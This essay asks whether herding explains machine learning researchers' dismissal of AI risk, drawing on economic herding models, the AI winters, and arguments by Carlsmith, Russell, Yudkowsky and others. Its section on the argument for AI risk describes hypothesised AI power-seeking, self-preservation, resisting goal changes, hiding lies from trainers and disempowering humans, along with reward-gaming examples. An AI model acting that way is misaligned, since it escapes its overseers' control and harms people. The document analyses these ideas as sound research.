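# Did Herding Explain Machine Learning's Dismissal of AI Risk?

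## What the herding charge says and how it could be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Before 2023, most prominent researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, treated AGI and any catastrophe from it as distant or unserious. A smaller number of researchers and writers took AI risk seriously. AI risk here means the risk that advanced AI escapes human control or causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The researchers who took it seriously often attributed their colleagues' disagreement to herding.

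Herding means that people converge on a view because others hold it or reward it, not because each has weighed the evidence. The charge is roughly that machine learning researchers picked up the idea from conferences and senior colleagues that serious people do not talk about AGI. On this account, many remembered the AI winters, the periods (chiefly the mid-1970s and the late 1980s to early 1990s) when funding and prestige for AI collapsed after failed promises. Those with doubts kept quiet to protect their reputations, others took the word of well-known skeptics, and few examined the argument itself. If this is right, the agreement of so many experts was much weaker evidence than their number suggests.

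The herding charge is about why machine learning researchers dismissed AI risk. It doesn't settle whether they were right, because a field can herd onto the right answer. C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for explaining how an opponent came to be wrong before showing that the opponent is wrong.

The charge is also hard to test because it depends on a counterfactual. Economists have studied herding mostly among investors. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) say an investor herds if she would have invested without knowing the decisions of others, but holds back once she learns that they have held back. By the same definition, a machine learning researcher herded on AI risk if she would have taken it more seriously had she not known what her colleagues thought. Nobody can observe what she would have thought without that knowledge, so the evidence has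 to be indirect.

### The argument for AI risk

Part of the charge is that skeptics, the researchers who judged AI risk remote, confused or not worth present attention, paid little attention to the argument for it. Checking this requires a statement of the argument. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave a careful version with six premises about the period up to 2070. Four steps are enough here:

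1. AGI is feasible within a relevant time, and people will have strong reasons to build it.
2. Its goals may differ from what its designers or users intended.
3. Agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, so that goals which look harmless can still be dangerous. This is the claim of instrumental convergence.
4. People may fail to correct such a system before it has taken power from them.

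The second premise is about alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Designers usually train a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system can do well on that measure without doing what they want. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head. A system may also learn the wrong goal from the right reward. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and left the chests shut.

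Instrumental convergence could make this a catastrophe rather than a nuisance. Carlsmith argues that power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition, so a system that plans and understands how power would help it will generally have an incentive to gain and keep power. Drawing on earlier writers, he lists self-preservation, protecting one's goals from change, better cognition, better technology, and more resources as means to that end. A simulated game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI is a rudimentary example. The hiding agents learned to seize and lock the movable blocks and ramps, although they were rewarded only for staying unseen. Carlsmith treats the thesis as an empirical claim that could be false, for instance if ordinary training steers systems away from plans that involve seizing power.

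Carlsmith thinks people might well notice early misbehavior and correct it. But a penalty for lying may teach a system to avoid only the lies its trainers would detect, and more capable systems are better at predicting which misdeeds people will catch. Competition could also push some developers to deploy systems they know are unreliable.

Someone can work through every premise and still think the disaster unlikely, so a low estimate is not by itself a sign of herding. Carlsmith himself put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and raised that to above 10% in May 2022. Thorstad rejects the argument at the third premise. He observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. An agent might likewise find power useful without pursuing it, let alone pursuing it to the point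 of disempowering humanity. He finds that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems on power-seeking establish that an agent would go that far. Carlsmith had considered a related objection, that humans seem not to be especially power-hungry, and answered that this depends on circumstances, since few people try to found a billion-dollar company but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check.

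A skeptic needs to refute only one premise of the argument for AI risk. A researcher who argued that AGI was out of reach for the relevant period had answered the argument, even if she never mentioned instrumental convergence. The fair test of a published dismissal is therefore whether it addresses at least one premise as its defenders stated it.

### Four ways a field can herd

The best-studied mechanism is the information cascade, in which people rationally copy earlier choices and ignore what they know themselves, so later opinions add no information. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates it with two neighboring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people know that A is slightly more likely to be better (51% to 49%), and each also has a private tip, all equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favor B, but the one person whose tip favors A arrives first and chooses A. The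 second person has a tip for B but can infer that the first had one for A. The two tips cancel, so she relies on the 51% odds and chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All hundred eat at A, although their pooled information makes it practically certain that B is better.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calculates how often this goes wrong. To apply its model here, suppose researchers decide one after another whether AI risk deserves attention. Both answers are equally likely at the start, and each researcher has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Each sees the earlier verdicts but not the signals behind them, and flips a coin if the evidence seems evenly balanced.

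The first researcher follows her signal. The second follows his if it agrees with her verdict, and flips a coin if it does not. The probability that both are right is therefore 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595, and the probability that both are wrong is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, their verdicts cancel out, and the third researcher is in the same position as the first.

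If the first two agree and the third has a signal pointing the other way, by Bayes' rule she should still give their view a probability of about 57%, so she joins them, and so does everyone after her. If the first two disagree, the process restarts, so the chance that the cascade settles on the wrong answer is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. One researcher judging alone would be wrong 30% of the time. A majority vote among 101 researchers who each followed their own signal would use all 101 signals and be wrong less than once in ten thousand times.

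Cascades are also fragile. The consensus rests on the signals of the first few people, so a little public information can overturn it, however many have joined since. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity enforced by punishing deviants, which tends to grow stronger as more people conform. They count medical practice and scientific theories among their examples. Doctors removed the tonsils of millions of children more or less routinely, without support from controlled studies, and at one time the operation was six times as common in New England as in Sweden. The model assumes that people see one another's choices but not their reasons, whereas scientists publish their reasons. It therefore fits best where a field has a known attitude to a question but few of its members have written about it.

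In reputational herding, people state the common view because being wrong alone hurts their reputations more than being wrong together. Keynes wrote in 1936 that it is better for one's reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, built a model in which managers mimic other managers' investments and ignore their own substantive information. Bikhchandani and Sharma explain the logic with two managers whose employers cannot tell whether they are able. Able managers receive the same informative signal, while poor ones receive independent noise. If the second manager copies the first and both lose money, the employer can attribute the losses to bad luck that affected two able people. If she invests differently and loses money, she looks incompetent. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a published comment on the model,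 showed that the herding does not in general depend on able people receiving correlated signals, so the mechanism requires less special conditions than Scharfstein and Stein believed.

For researchers, hiring committees, reviewers and funders take the employer's place. Whether eminent people herd less is disputed. The model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a study of stock analysts, implies that they do, because a high reputation gives them confidence in their own information and protects them if things go badly. This prediction departs from earlier research. If it holds for scientists, fear for reputation better explains silence among doctoral students than confident dismissals by famous professors.

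In pluralistic ignorance, many people privately doubt a view that each believes the others hold. This can persist after most people have stopped holding the view, because silence looks like agreement. The economist Timur Kuran has studied how people conceal their preferences under social pressure and how quickly the concealment can end. Suppose ten researchers all privately doubt that AI risk is nonsense. Two of them would say so once one colleague had, a third once two had, a fourth once three had, and so on up to the tenth. Nobody will go first, so the group seems to agree that AI risk is nonsense. If one of the two most willing becomes slightly bolder and speaks unprompted, the other follows, then the third, and soon all ten have spoken, even though their private opinions have barely changed.

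Deference, finally, is adopting a view because someone judged more expert holds it. Nobody can avoid it. As Bikhchandani and colleagues point out, very few people have examined the evidence that the earth is round, and even physicists must take most major theories on trust. But in their model, deference can also keep a group from learning what its members know. If the first person's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time, each later person does best to follow the first, so the whole group is right 71% of the time, however large it is. If the first person had been slightly less reliable than the rest, the second would have used his own signal, and those after him would have had more information. In machine learning, it is also unclear who the expert is, since people skilled at building current systems may not necessarily be skilled at forecasting future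 ones.

### How many opinions a consensus contains

Statistics offers a rough measure of what such dependence does to a consensus. Suppose *n* people estimate some quantity, each with an error of the same typical size, and every pair of errors has correlation *r*. Averaging the estimates then reduces the error only as much as averaging a smaller number of fully independent estimates would. That effective number is

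*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

A hundred people count as a hundred when *r* = 0, but as about three (100 / 30.7) when *r* = 0.3. A thousand people with that same correlation still count as about three, because the formula can never exceed 1/*r*.

The formula supports part of the concerned researchers' argument, that the number of skeptics was a poor guide to the strength of the skeptics' case. But it is not evidence of herding, because errors can also correlate for other reasons. A hundred people who read the same inaccurate thermometer will make the same mistake without consulting one another.

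### Other reasons to agree

Bikhchandani and Sharma call this second kind of agreement "spurious herding". When interest rates rise suddenly, many investors sell shares at once, but each may be responding to the news and not to the other investors. They warn that it may be impossible to tell the two kinds apart in practice. They also describe a model in which people make the same decision in a well-informed market, because most of them have the same accurate information, and in a poorly informed one, because they wrongly suppose that others know something. Unanimous dismissal of AI risk in machine learning could likewise arise because everyone had studied the argument and found it unconvincing, or because each person assumed that somebody else had studied it.

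The simplest rival explanation is that researchers were responding to the same evidence. For most of the period before 2023, AI systems were weak. They did one narrow thing, often failed when conditions changed, and took great labor to make work. People who worked with these systems every day had good reason to think AGI was far off, and each could reach that conclusion without relying on the others' opinions.

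Another rival explanation is a shared standard of evidence. Machine learning is an experimental and partly mathematical field, and its researchers expect a claim to come with a measured result or a proof. The argument for AI risk was mostly informal reasoning about systems that did not exist. Thorstad reports that some theorists set out to prove theorems about power-seeking because the informal arguments had failed to persuade. A researcher who applies a demanding standard consistently is not herding, even if she learned the standard from her teachers. But she would also have to suspend judgment on forecasts that AGI is centuries away, since they too are speculation about systems that do not exist. A shared standard therefore explains silence about AI risk better than it explains confident denial.

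These explanations can all be partly true, so the charge is a claim about how much of the dismissal herding explains. Some researchers may have weighed the evidence while others copied them, and one person may have had both a good reason for doubt and a career reason for not looking further.

### What would tell them apart

We would expect most researchers to have dismissed AI risk under either herding or its rival explanations, so the dismissal alone cannot show which is correct. Testing the herding charge requires observations that would differ depending on the explanation.

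| Prediction of herding | Mechanisms behind it | What the rivals lead one to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Private views differ from public ones | Reputational herding, pluralistic ignorance | People say roughly what they think |
| People misjudge colleagues' views, and overrate their skepticism | Pluralistic ignorance | Guesses are about right, or err in no particular direction |
| Hearing the argument changes minds | Information cascade, deference | Little change, since people have already weighed it |
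| Views follow status more than results | Deference, reputational herding | Views move when systems improve |
| Published reasons miss the premises | Any of the four | Published reasons deny a premise or name the missing evidence |

No single row tests the whole charge. People in a cascade sincerely think the common view is more likely to be right because they have seen others choose it. If they gave the same view in an anonymous survey, that would count against reputational herding but not against a cascade. Someone who fears for her reputation, by contrast, may be persuaded by an argument in private and still not change what she says in public.

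Each observation could also be explained by something other than herding. People may misjudge what their colleagues think because the most vocal ones are unrepresentative, even if everyone in the field formed their opinion independently. A researcher who changes her mind on hearing the argument may never have heard it before, and her ignorance counts as herding only if her colleagues' attitude kept her from looking into it. A change of mind that fades within weeks may reflect the skill of the person who made the case. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect a scientific theory's success to depend on the reputation of its early proponents, but eminent people sometimes speak up just as the results change, which makes it hard to separate the influence of their status from that of the results.

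Weak published reasons also need to be interpreted with care. A common objection to the argument for AI risk is that humans seek power because evolution selected for it, and AI systems will have no such history. Carlsmith notes that some versions of this objection fail to address instrumental convergence, the claim that power-seeking comes from planning toward a goal and needs no evolutionary origin. A stronger version addresses it with the claim that developers can train systems not to seek power, whereas evolution did not select against power-seeking in humans. An author who had the stronger version in mind may have published the weaker one in a short newspaper piece.

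An observation supports the herding charge only if it is more likely under herding than under the rival explanations, and how strongly it does so depends on how much more likely it is. Suppose someone initially gives herding a 50% chance. A finding that had an 80% chance of appearing under herding and a 70% chance otherwise should raise her estimate to about 53%. If those chances were 60% and 10%, the finding should raise it to about 86%. A vivid anecdote about a conference may be evidence of the first kind, since any large field produces such anecdotes.

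Machine learning is in one respect easier to study than the financial markets for which economists built these models. Bikhchandani and Sharma write that researchers can observe trades in those markets but lack data on what traders expect. Machine learning researchers have answered surveys about their own beliefs and those of their colleagues, and some have been interviewed by people who presented the argument to them.

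## How concerned researchers explained the field's dismissal

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the leading AI textbook, offered the charity evaluator GiveWell an early explanation of why his colleagues gave AI risk so little attention. GiveWell published its notes as *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). Russell returned to the question in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers with a chapter on the debate.

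Others offered their own explanations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the alignment-focused Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, classified the skeptics' arguments and the causes he saw behind them. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, wrote the post *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML* (2022). The machine learning researcher David Krueger wrote a *New Scientist* article titled *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?* (2023) online and *Facing AI extinction* in print.

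| Author | Main explanation | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Russell to GiveWell, 2014 | The topic seemed unserious or hostile to AI, took time from other work and had no technical framework | A workshop he had run; a panel's conclusion |
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | People hide their alarm until others show theirs | A psychology experiment, a conference panel, a survey, historical cases |
| Russell, 2019 | Researchers defended AI against what they took to be attacks | Quotations from skeptics, with motives inferred |
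| Yampolskiy, 2021 | Ignorance of the literature, wrong expertise, conflict of interest | Quotations and analogies |
| Bensinger, 2022 | Researchers who change their minds keep quiet for fear of sounding strange | Personal observation |
| Krueger, 2023 | Failed hype narrowed the field's ambitions, and researchers do not know the arguments | Personal experience |

Only some of these explanations involve herding. The others would apply even if researchers did not know one another's opinions.

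### Reasons that need no herd

Russell told GiveWell that most experts were working on problems that mattered in the near future, and that working on abstract long-term risks would take time away from those problems. The key obstacle, according to the notes of the conversation, was the lack of a technical framework for studying the risks. He proposed a retreat for about a dozen researchers, who would then need a few years to publish a framework and produce some useful results. Until then, he thought funding from the main US government funders of science was conceivable but unlikely. A researcher working in complete isolation would have had the same reasons not to work on AI risk.

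He also granted that the case for putting the subject off had been stronger between about 2004 and 2009. Since then, progress had sped up in many parts of AI, and the economic incentives to build it had become strong. This limits the charge, because a researcher who dismissed the subject in 2009 had a better excuse than one who did so in 2019. Russell's evidence that the field was uninterested came from "The Big Picture", a workshop he ran in the late 1990s. It gave him the impression that most people in AI did not want to focus on the long-term effects of major advances. His impression rests on one meeting and does not show why they were uninterested.

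Russell's own history suggests that a person can take years to become convinced that AI risk is important without being ignorant or afraid. The first edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig, published in 1995, has a final section titled "What If We Do Succeed?", which reaches no firm conclusion. In *Human Compatible*, Russell says that by 2013, eighteen years after the textbook raised the question, he had become convinced that the issue was possibly the most important one facing humanity.

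Yudkowsky describes another mistake, made by heads of AI laboratories who wrote popular articles arguing that AGI was far off. He says they argued this because they did not know how to build it, had to work long hours to get impressive results, and saw every day how stupid their systems were. He thinks they were estimating how long AGI would take with their current tools, even though one machine learning graduate student could often do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years earlier. If he is right, hundreds of researchers could have made the same mistake independently.

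Yudkowsky's historical examples fit that explanation better than they fit herding. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Both men knew as much about their problem as anyone alive, so they had no better-informed colleagues to defer to. However, Yudkowsky chose cases in which the forecast failed, and he concedes that people have also said "fifty years" and been right.

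### Not knowing the argument

Krueger writes that, in his experience, AI researchers are often ignorant of the arguments for extinction risk. He says that by 2012, several cycles of hype had led most of them to stop asking what would happen if they replicated human intelligence and to focus on narrower tasks such as autonomous driving. When outsiders raised the question again, he says, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction. If he is right, the ignorance was a product of herding, because the field's attitude discouraged its members from looking into the arguments. His evidence is his ten years in the field, and he does not say how many colleagues he asked or what they knew.

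Bensinger also thought that many researchers had never heard the argument in any detail. His post grew out of a Twitter exchange in which someone had said that nobody had laid out the case for the risks very clearly, and that such a serious claim rightly carried a high burden of proof. Bensinger replied that there was an almost overwhelming number of introductions, and he listed nearly fifty. The disagreement matters because researchers can't be blamed for overlooking a case that nobody had made well. Few of the works on his list had appeared at the conferences where machine learning researchers publish, and many were blog posts.

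Yampolskiy distinguishes people who have not read the literature from people who have met only weak versions of the argument and so feel justified in rejecting it. He says an expert in AI is not necessarily an expert in AI safety, just as an expert on cement may know little about where to put emergency exits. That is true, but it leaves few people qualified to disagree with him, since people seldom specialize in AI safety unless they are already worried. Yampolskiy also says that an intelligent person can hardly study the best literature and still see no scientific merit in it, but Thorstad studied it closely and found that its central arguments failed.

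Russell allowed that there might be reasonable objections to worrying about AI risk but said he had yet to see any. Under the heading "Instantly regrettable remarks", *Human Compatible* lists arguments from well-known AI researchers without naming them. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, so there is no reason to worry about superhuman AI. Another makes the same point about the strength of horses. Neither addresses any premise of the argument for AI risk. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), a magazine article based on the chapter, he calls such remarks a few of the dozens he had read or heard at conferences. However, he was picking out the worst, and an offhand remark at a conference may not be the speaker's real reason for dismissing the risk.

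The blogger Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* (2020) of Russell's *Human Compatible*, agreed that the objections were contrived. But he noted that Russell defended a much weaker claim than the one the philosopher Nick Bostrom explored in *Superintelligence* (2014). Russell argued only that AI would eventually become smarter than people if technology kept advancing, and that this might be worth worrying about. A researcher who knew the subject from Bostrom may have been rejecting the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence, which Russell's case did not require.

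### Self-interest

Yampolskiy writes most about conflict of interest. An AI researcher's career, funding, prestige and stock options may all depend on unobstructed development, and she may reasonably fear that any concession would lead to regulation or even a ban. He compares the industry to tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and to oil companies, which dismissed concerns about climate change "despite knowing better". The comparison is hard to reconcile with his charge of ignorance, since researchers who have never read the arguments cannot be concealing them. His most direct evidence is that a paper on deliberately malevolent AI led some senior researchers to contact its authors, worried about what it might do to the development and funding of AI research. Those researchers evidently cared about funding, but Yampolskiy does not show that it shaped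 what they believed about the risk.

Bensinger thought salaries explained only a small part of the dismissal, because researchers could have talked about AGI far more than they did without coming close to having to quit, and many had other good jobs open to them or cared about more than money. He also saw an incentive to play AI up, since doing so makes a researcher's work sound important. Self-interest alone therefore doesn't clearly predict that researchers would dismiss AGI. If it were the main cause, we would expect people with more money at stake to be more dismissive, but none of these authors checked whether they were.

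Some of these interests are psychological. Russell suspected that AI researchers naturally wanted to disprove what he calls the gorilla problem. Gorillas lost control of their fate to humans, and the problem is whether humans can keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves. If human-level AI is impossible, the problem disappears. Yampolskiy cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's suggestion that machines able to outperform people threaten a person's sense of self-worth. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, later described a similar reluctance in himself. Such motives would weaken the consensus as evidence in much the same way as herding, but they are distinct from it, since a researcher with no colleagues might still want to believe that her life's work was harmless.

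### Loyalty and stigma

Colleagues' opinions matter more directly in Russell's account of defensiveness. He told GiveWell that some people in AI saw claims of risk as an attack on the field by technophobes. Some also regarded the subject as less than serious, because for years it had been a topic for science fiction and for a fringe of the AI community that usually lacked strong technical credentials.

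In 2019 Russell called the field's defensive reaction tribalism. His main example was a report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Russell found no argument or evidence for this claim, and thought it odd to defend AI by saying that it would never succeed. He suspected that the writers were closing ranks against criticism. This inference is weak, since a report for a wide readership may leave out an argument for many reasons. But Russell avoids Bulverism, because he argues against the claim as well as guessing at the motive.

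Russell discusses a more telling case, a *Popular Science* article titled "Bill Gates Fears AI, but AI Researchers Know Better", which said that genuine AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence. According to Russell, the writer had interviewed four researchers, all of whom said that the long-term safety of AI was an important issue. Someone can believe that without worrying about superintelligence. But a researcher who learned her colleagues' views from such articles would probably have overestimated how dismissive they were, which is the kind of misperception that pluralistic ignorance depends on.

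Bensinger attributed the dismissal mainly to stigma. He thought that machine learning researchers who changed their minds about AGI usually did not say so loudly to their peers, because they did not want to sound like weird outsiders and their peers might take the news as an attack on the field. Most scientists were also unused to forecasting technology or choosing research by its long-term effects on society, which is more a professional norm than a fear. If Bensinger is right, private opinion should have shifted more than public opinion, but he measured neither.

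One commenter on the post described a workplace where mentioning AGI safety was a faux pas, even over lunch, because it distracted people from their work, implied that work they cared about was harmful, and marked the speaker as low status. Avoiding a distraction is an ordinary way to save time, but someone who stays silent to avoid seeming rude or low status is responding to what her colleagues reward. The commenter added that the group was not working on anything much like AGI.

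### Smoke under the door

In his essay, Yudkowsky compares AI researchers to the subjects of a 1968 experiment. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out questionnaires in a room as smoke began to enter it. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned apathy responded only 10% of the time. When three real students sat together, someone responded in only three of eight groups. If each student had behaved as they would have alone, someone would have responded in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

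Yudkowsky attributed the result to pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each student tries to appear calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm helps because everyone who hears it knows that leaving is now socially acceptable. He argued that AGI would have no such alarm. The signs would always be open to dispute, and researchers would go on feeling it was too early to worry until very near the end.

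Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, provisionally accepted that fear of embarrassment makes groups slower to respond to danger. But she pointed out that Darley and Latané themselves favored a somewhat different explanation, in which people fail to see the smoke as a danger because everyone around them is relaxed. In that explanation people take others' calm as evidence, much as in an information cascade, whereas on Yudkowsky's reading they feel fear but hide it.

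Grace also doubted that people wait for alarms. When the experiment was rerun with a fire alarm ringing, the person surrounded by actors still stayed in the room. She thought concern more often grows gradually, as evidence builds up and a few brave people accept the embarrassment of speaking early. If she is right, opinion in machine learning should have shifted gradually as systems improved, whereas Yudkowsky's account suggests it should have changed little.

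The analogy also assumes that AI researchers could all see signs of danger, as every student in the experiment could see the smoke. But researchers disagreed about whether there were any such signs, and skeptics who saw none didn't need a social reason to dismiss the risk.

Yudkowsky's evidence from AI itself is thinner. At one conference, most of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, while two panelists stayed quiet. He asked the panel for the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two people answered tentatively. One named a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them, and the other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, a new result unexpectedly raised the best Winograd score, though not to 80%. Yudkowsky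 concluded that the panelists' confidence had not come from any model of future progress.

That may be so, but his question was harder than it looks. A parent can be sure that her baby won't run a marathon in the next ten years and still be unable to name the least impressive thing the baby won't do by spring. The two silent panelists may have been hiding their doubts, or they may not have had an answer.

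Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 researchers who had presented at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Those asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people gave a combined forecast that reached 50% after 121 years. A random subset was asked about every task instead, and its forecast reached 50% after 44 years. Yudkowsky blamed the gap on people giving socially desirable answers to a question they could not answer. In the comments on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, one reader suggested a simpler cause: the people asked about occupations had first dated the automation of several particular jobs, each harder than the last, and may have pushed the final answer later to be consistent. Another commenter confirmed the order of the questions. The first reader still thought the gap was strong evidence that respondents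 had not thought about the matter for even five minutes beforehand, but that could be true even if they weren't following anyone.

### Deference and copying

Krueger's account of his own thinking is the clearest example of deference. Before 2012 he already knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist being shut down, but he set it aside, partly because he "figured researchers must have good reasons not to be worried". He also did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime, which would have given him some reason to set the argument aside anyway. He gave this account more than ten years later, after he had changed his mind.

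Yampolskiy found skeptics who appealed openly to majority opinion. He quotes two who called the probability of a "singularity" in the foreseeable future exceedingly small and added that most leading AI researchers agreed. He replies that they misrepresent what researchers think, and that a vote cannot settle a scientific question anyway. However, none of the five authors documents an information cascade, which would require dated records of what particular people thought before and after they learned their colleagues' views.

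Concerned researchers also relied on consensus and status. Yampolskiy defines AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk", by which he means the consensus of people who work on AI safety. The remedies he takes from Baum include damaging the reputations of those who spread misinformation, and building both an expert consensus and the perception of one. Alexander valued *Human Compatible* partly because it showed that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. In his *Book Review*, he imagines his mother nodding along because a famous professor must know his stuff. If opinion in machine learning did follow status, such methods could have made researchers more worried without getting them to examine the argument, so a later shift toward concern would not prove that they had examined it.

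## The AI winters and the poor reputation of human-level AI

Krueger blamed cycles of hype for narrowing the field's aims, and the first cycle began with AI's founders. In 1957 Herbert Simon said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be designing better machines by about 1978, but by 1970 he had moved his forecast to about 1994. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates the peak of the hype to 1956–1973.

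A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50. They answered before the funding cuts of 1973, so the cuts cannot explain all of the field's later caution.

### Two collapses

Historians disagree about when the first winter began and how severe it was. In 1966 an advisory committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none would soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. A 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. According to the encyclopedia article *AI winter*, the US defense research agency DARPA cut its academic AI funding in 1973 and 1974. But Nils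 Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist who wrote a history of the field, called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up.

Researchers were also learning from the failures of their own programs. Danny Hillis, who visited the AI laboratory at MIT as a freshman in 1974, recalled that it was growing explosively. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, methods that had worked in simple demonstrations were failing on larger problems. Muehlhauser's sources all seemed to agree that by the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to see how difficult human-level AI would be.

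The second boom was in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on a narrow task. One configured orders for a computer manufacturer and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. *Machinery of the Mind* (Johnson, 1984) describes companies showing off their products at the 1984 convention of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). That year, senior researchers on an AAAI panel introduced the term "AI winter" as a warning. The moderator, Drew McDermott, said the field could avoid one by disciplining itself and educating the public.

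The AI winter came anyway. The market for Lisp machines, computers built to run a programming language popular in AI, collapsed in 1987. The Strategic Computing Initiative, a US military program, cancelled new spending on AI in 1988, and expert systems reached their low point around 1993.

This second collapse was poor evidence about human-level AI. Muehlhauser thinks the boom was mainly about narrow commercial tools, and a search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated from computing power and had little to do with expert systems. The collapse exposed the limits of one approach, but hardly anyone had claimed it would soon produce human-level AI. AGI may have become less respectable merely by association with expert systems, which had disappointed their buyers.

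Muehlhauser also found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. This silence continued through the boom of the early 1980s, when funding was plentiful, so a lack of money doesn't fully explain it. Some older researchers remembered the failed forecasts of the 1960s and cautioned younger colleagues against overclaiming. Those warnings may have passed on a lesson or a taboo.

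### Evidence from the time

McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had always been on the border of respectability, and therefore of "crackpottery". In the mid-2000s, Kassan's *A.I. Gone Awry*, published in *Skeptic* magazine, still called the search for human-level AI futile.

The best-known report of stigma comes from Markoff (2005), who wrote in the *New York Times* article *Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People* that at the field's low point some computer scientists and software engineers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like wild-eyed dreamers. *Possible explanations for the slow progress of AI research* (2019), a blog post, repeats the claim but changes the avoided term to "human level" artificial intelligence. The change matters because someone who relabels her software to please a customer has expressed no view about AGI.

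Markoff was writing just after five driverless vehicles had completed a 132-mile course through the Nevada desert. *behind artificial intelligence* (2005), another blog post, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec on this result. He said many informed observers had expected the problems to remain unsolved for decades, an opinion "based on decades of disappointing experimental results", but that now everyone knew differently. His account suggests that poor results had made researchers pessimistic and that better results changed their minds.

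Nilsson thought concern for respectability affected what researchers worked on. In a passage that Bostrom quotes in *Superintelligence* and Ciro Santilli reproduces in his online notes on AGI, Nilsson reports hearing colleagues say, "let us not risk losing our respectability." He thought this had led the field to concentrate on "weak AI", meaning aids to human thought, and to neglect "strong AI", the attempt to mechanize human-level intelligence. This is better evidence of reputational herding than Markoff's report because Nilsson says he heard the motive from the researchers themselves, though he doesn't name them or say how many there were.

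In 2005 Nilsson published an article in *AI Magazine* titled "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", evidently anticipating his colleagues' reaction. He argued that real human-level AI could do most of the tasks people perform for pay, and that researchers should build general systems that start with few built-in abilities and can learn those jobs. In the slides for a 2008 Stanford lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, he lists fields that were using AI's tools, from genomics to aeronautics, then observes that little work was being done toward human-level AI and asks why. Part of the answer may be that these tools were useful and researchers could make a good living by applying them.

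Doug Lenat, who had worked since the 1980s on giving computers common sense, published a retrospective in *AI Magazine* in 2008, "The Voice of the Turtle: Whatever Happened to AI?" It grew out of a light-hearted talk whose audience included many people no longer active in AI. Lenat joked that these people had aged, reformed, given up or redefined the problem. Those who gave up may simply have learned how hard the problem was, but others may have redefined it because they wanted an easier or more respectable goal.

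Researchers who still wanted to build human-level AI created their own meetings, including an annual AGI conference that began in 2008. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Adams, Arel and colleagues describe the "AI and AGI communities" as two groups and say that AI had largely settled for narrow systems after "many valiant efforts" at general intelligence. They had as much reason as anyone to complain of stigma, but they thought the greatest impediment to progress, apart from the technical challenges, was the lack of a common framework for collaborating and comparing results.

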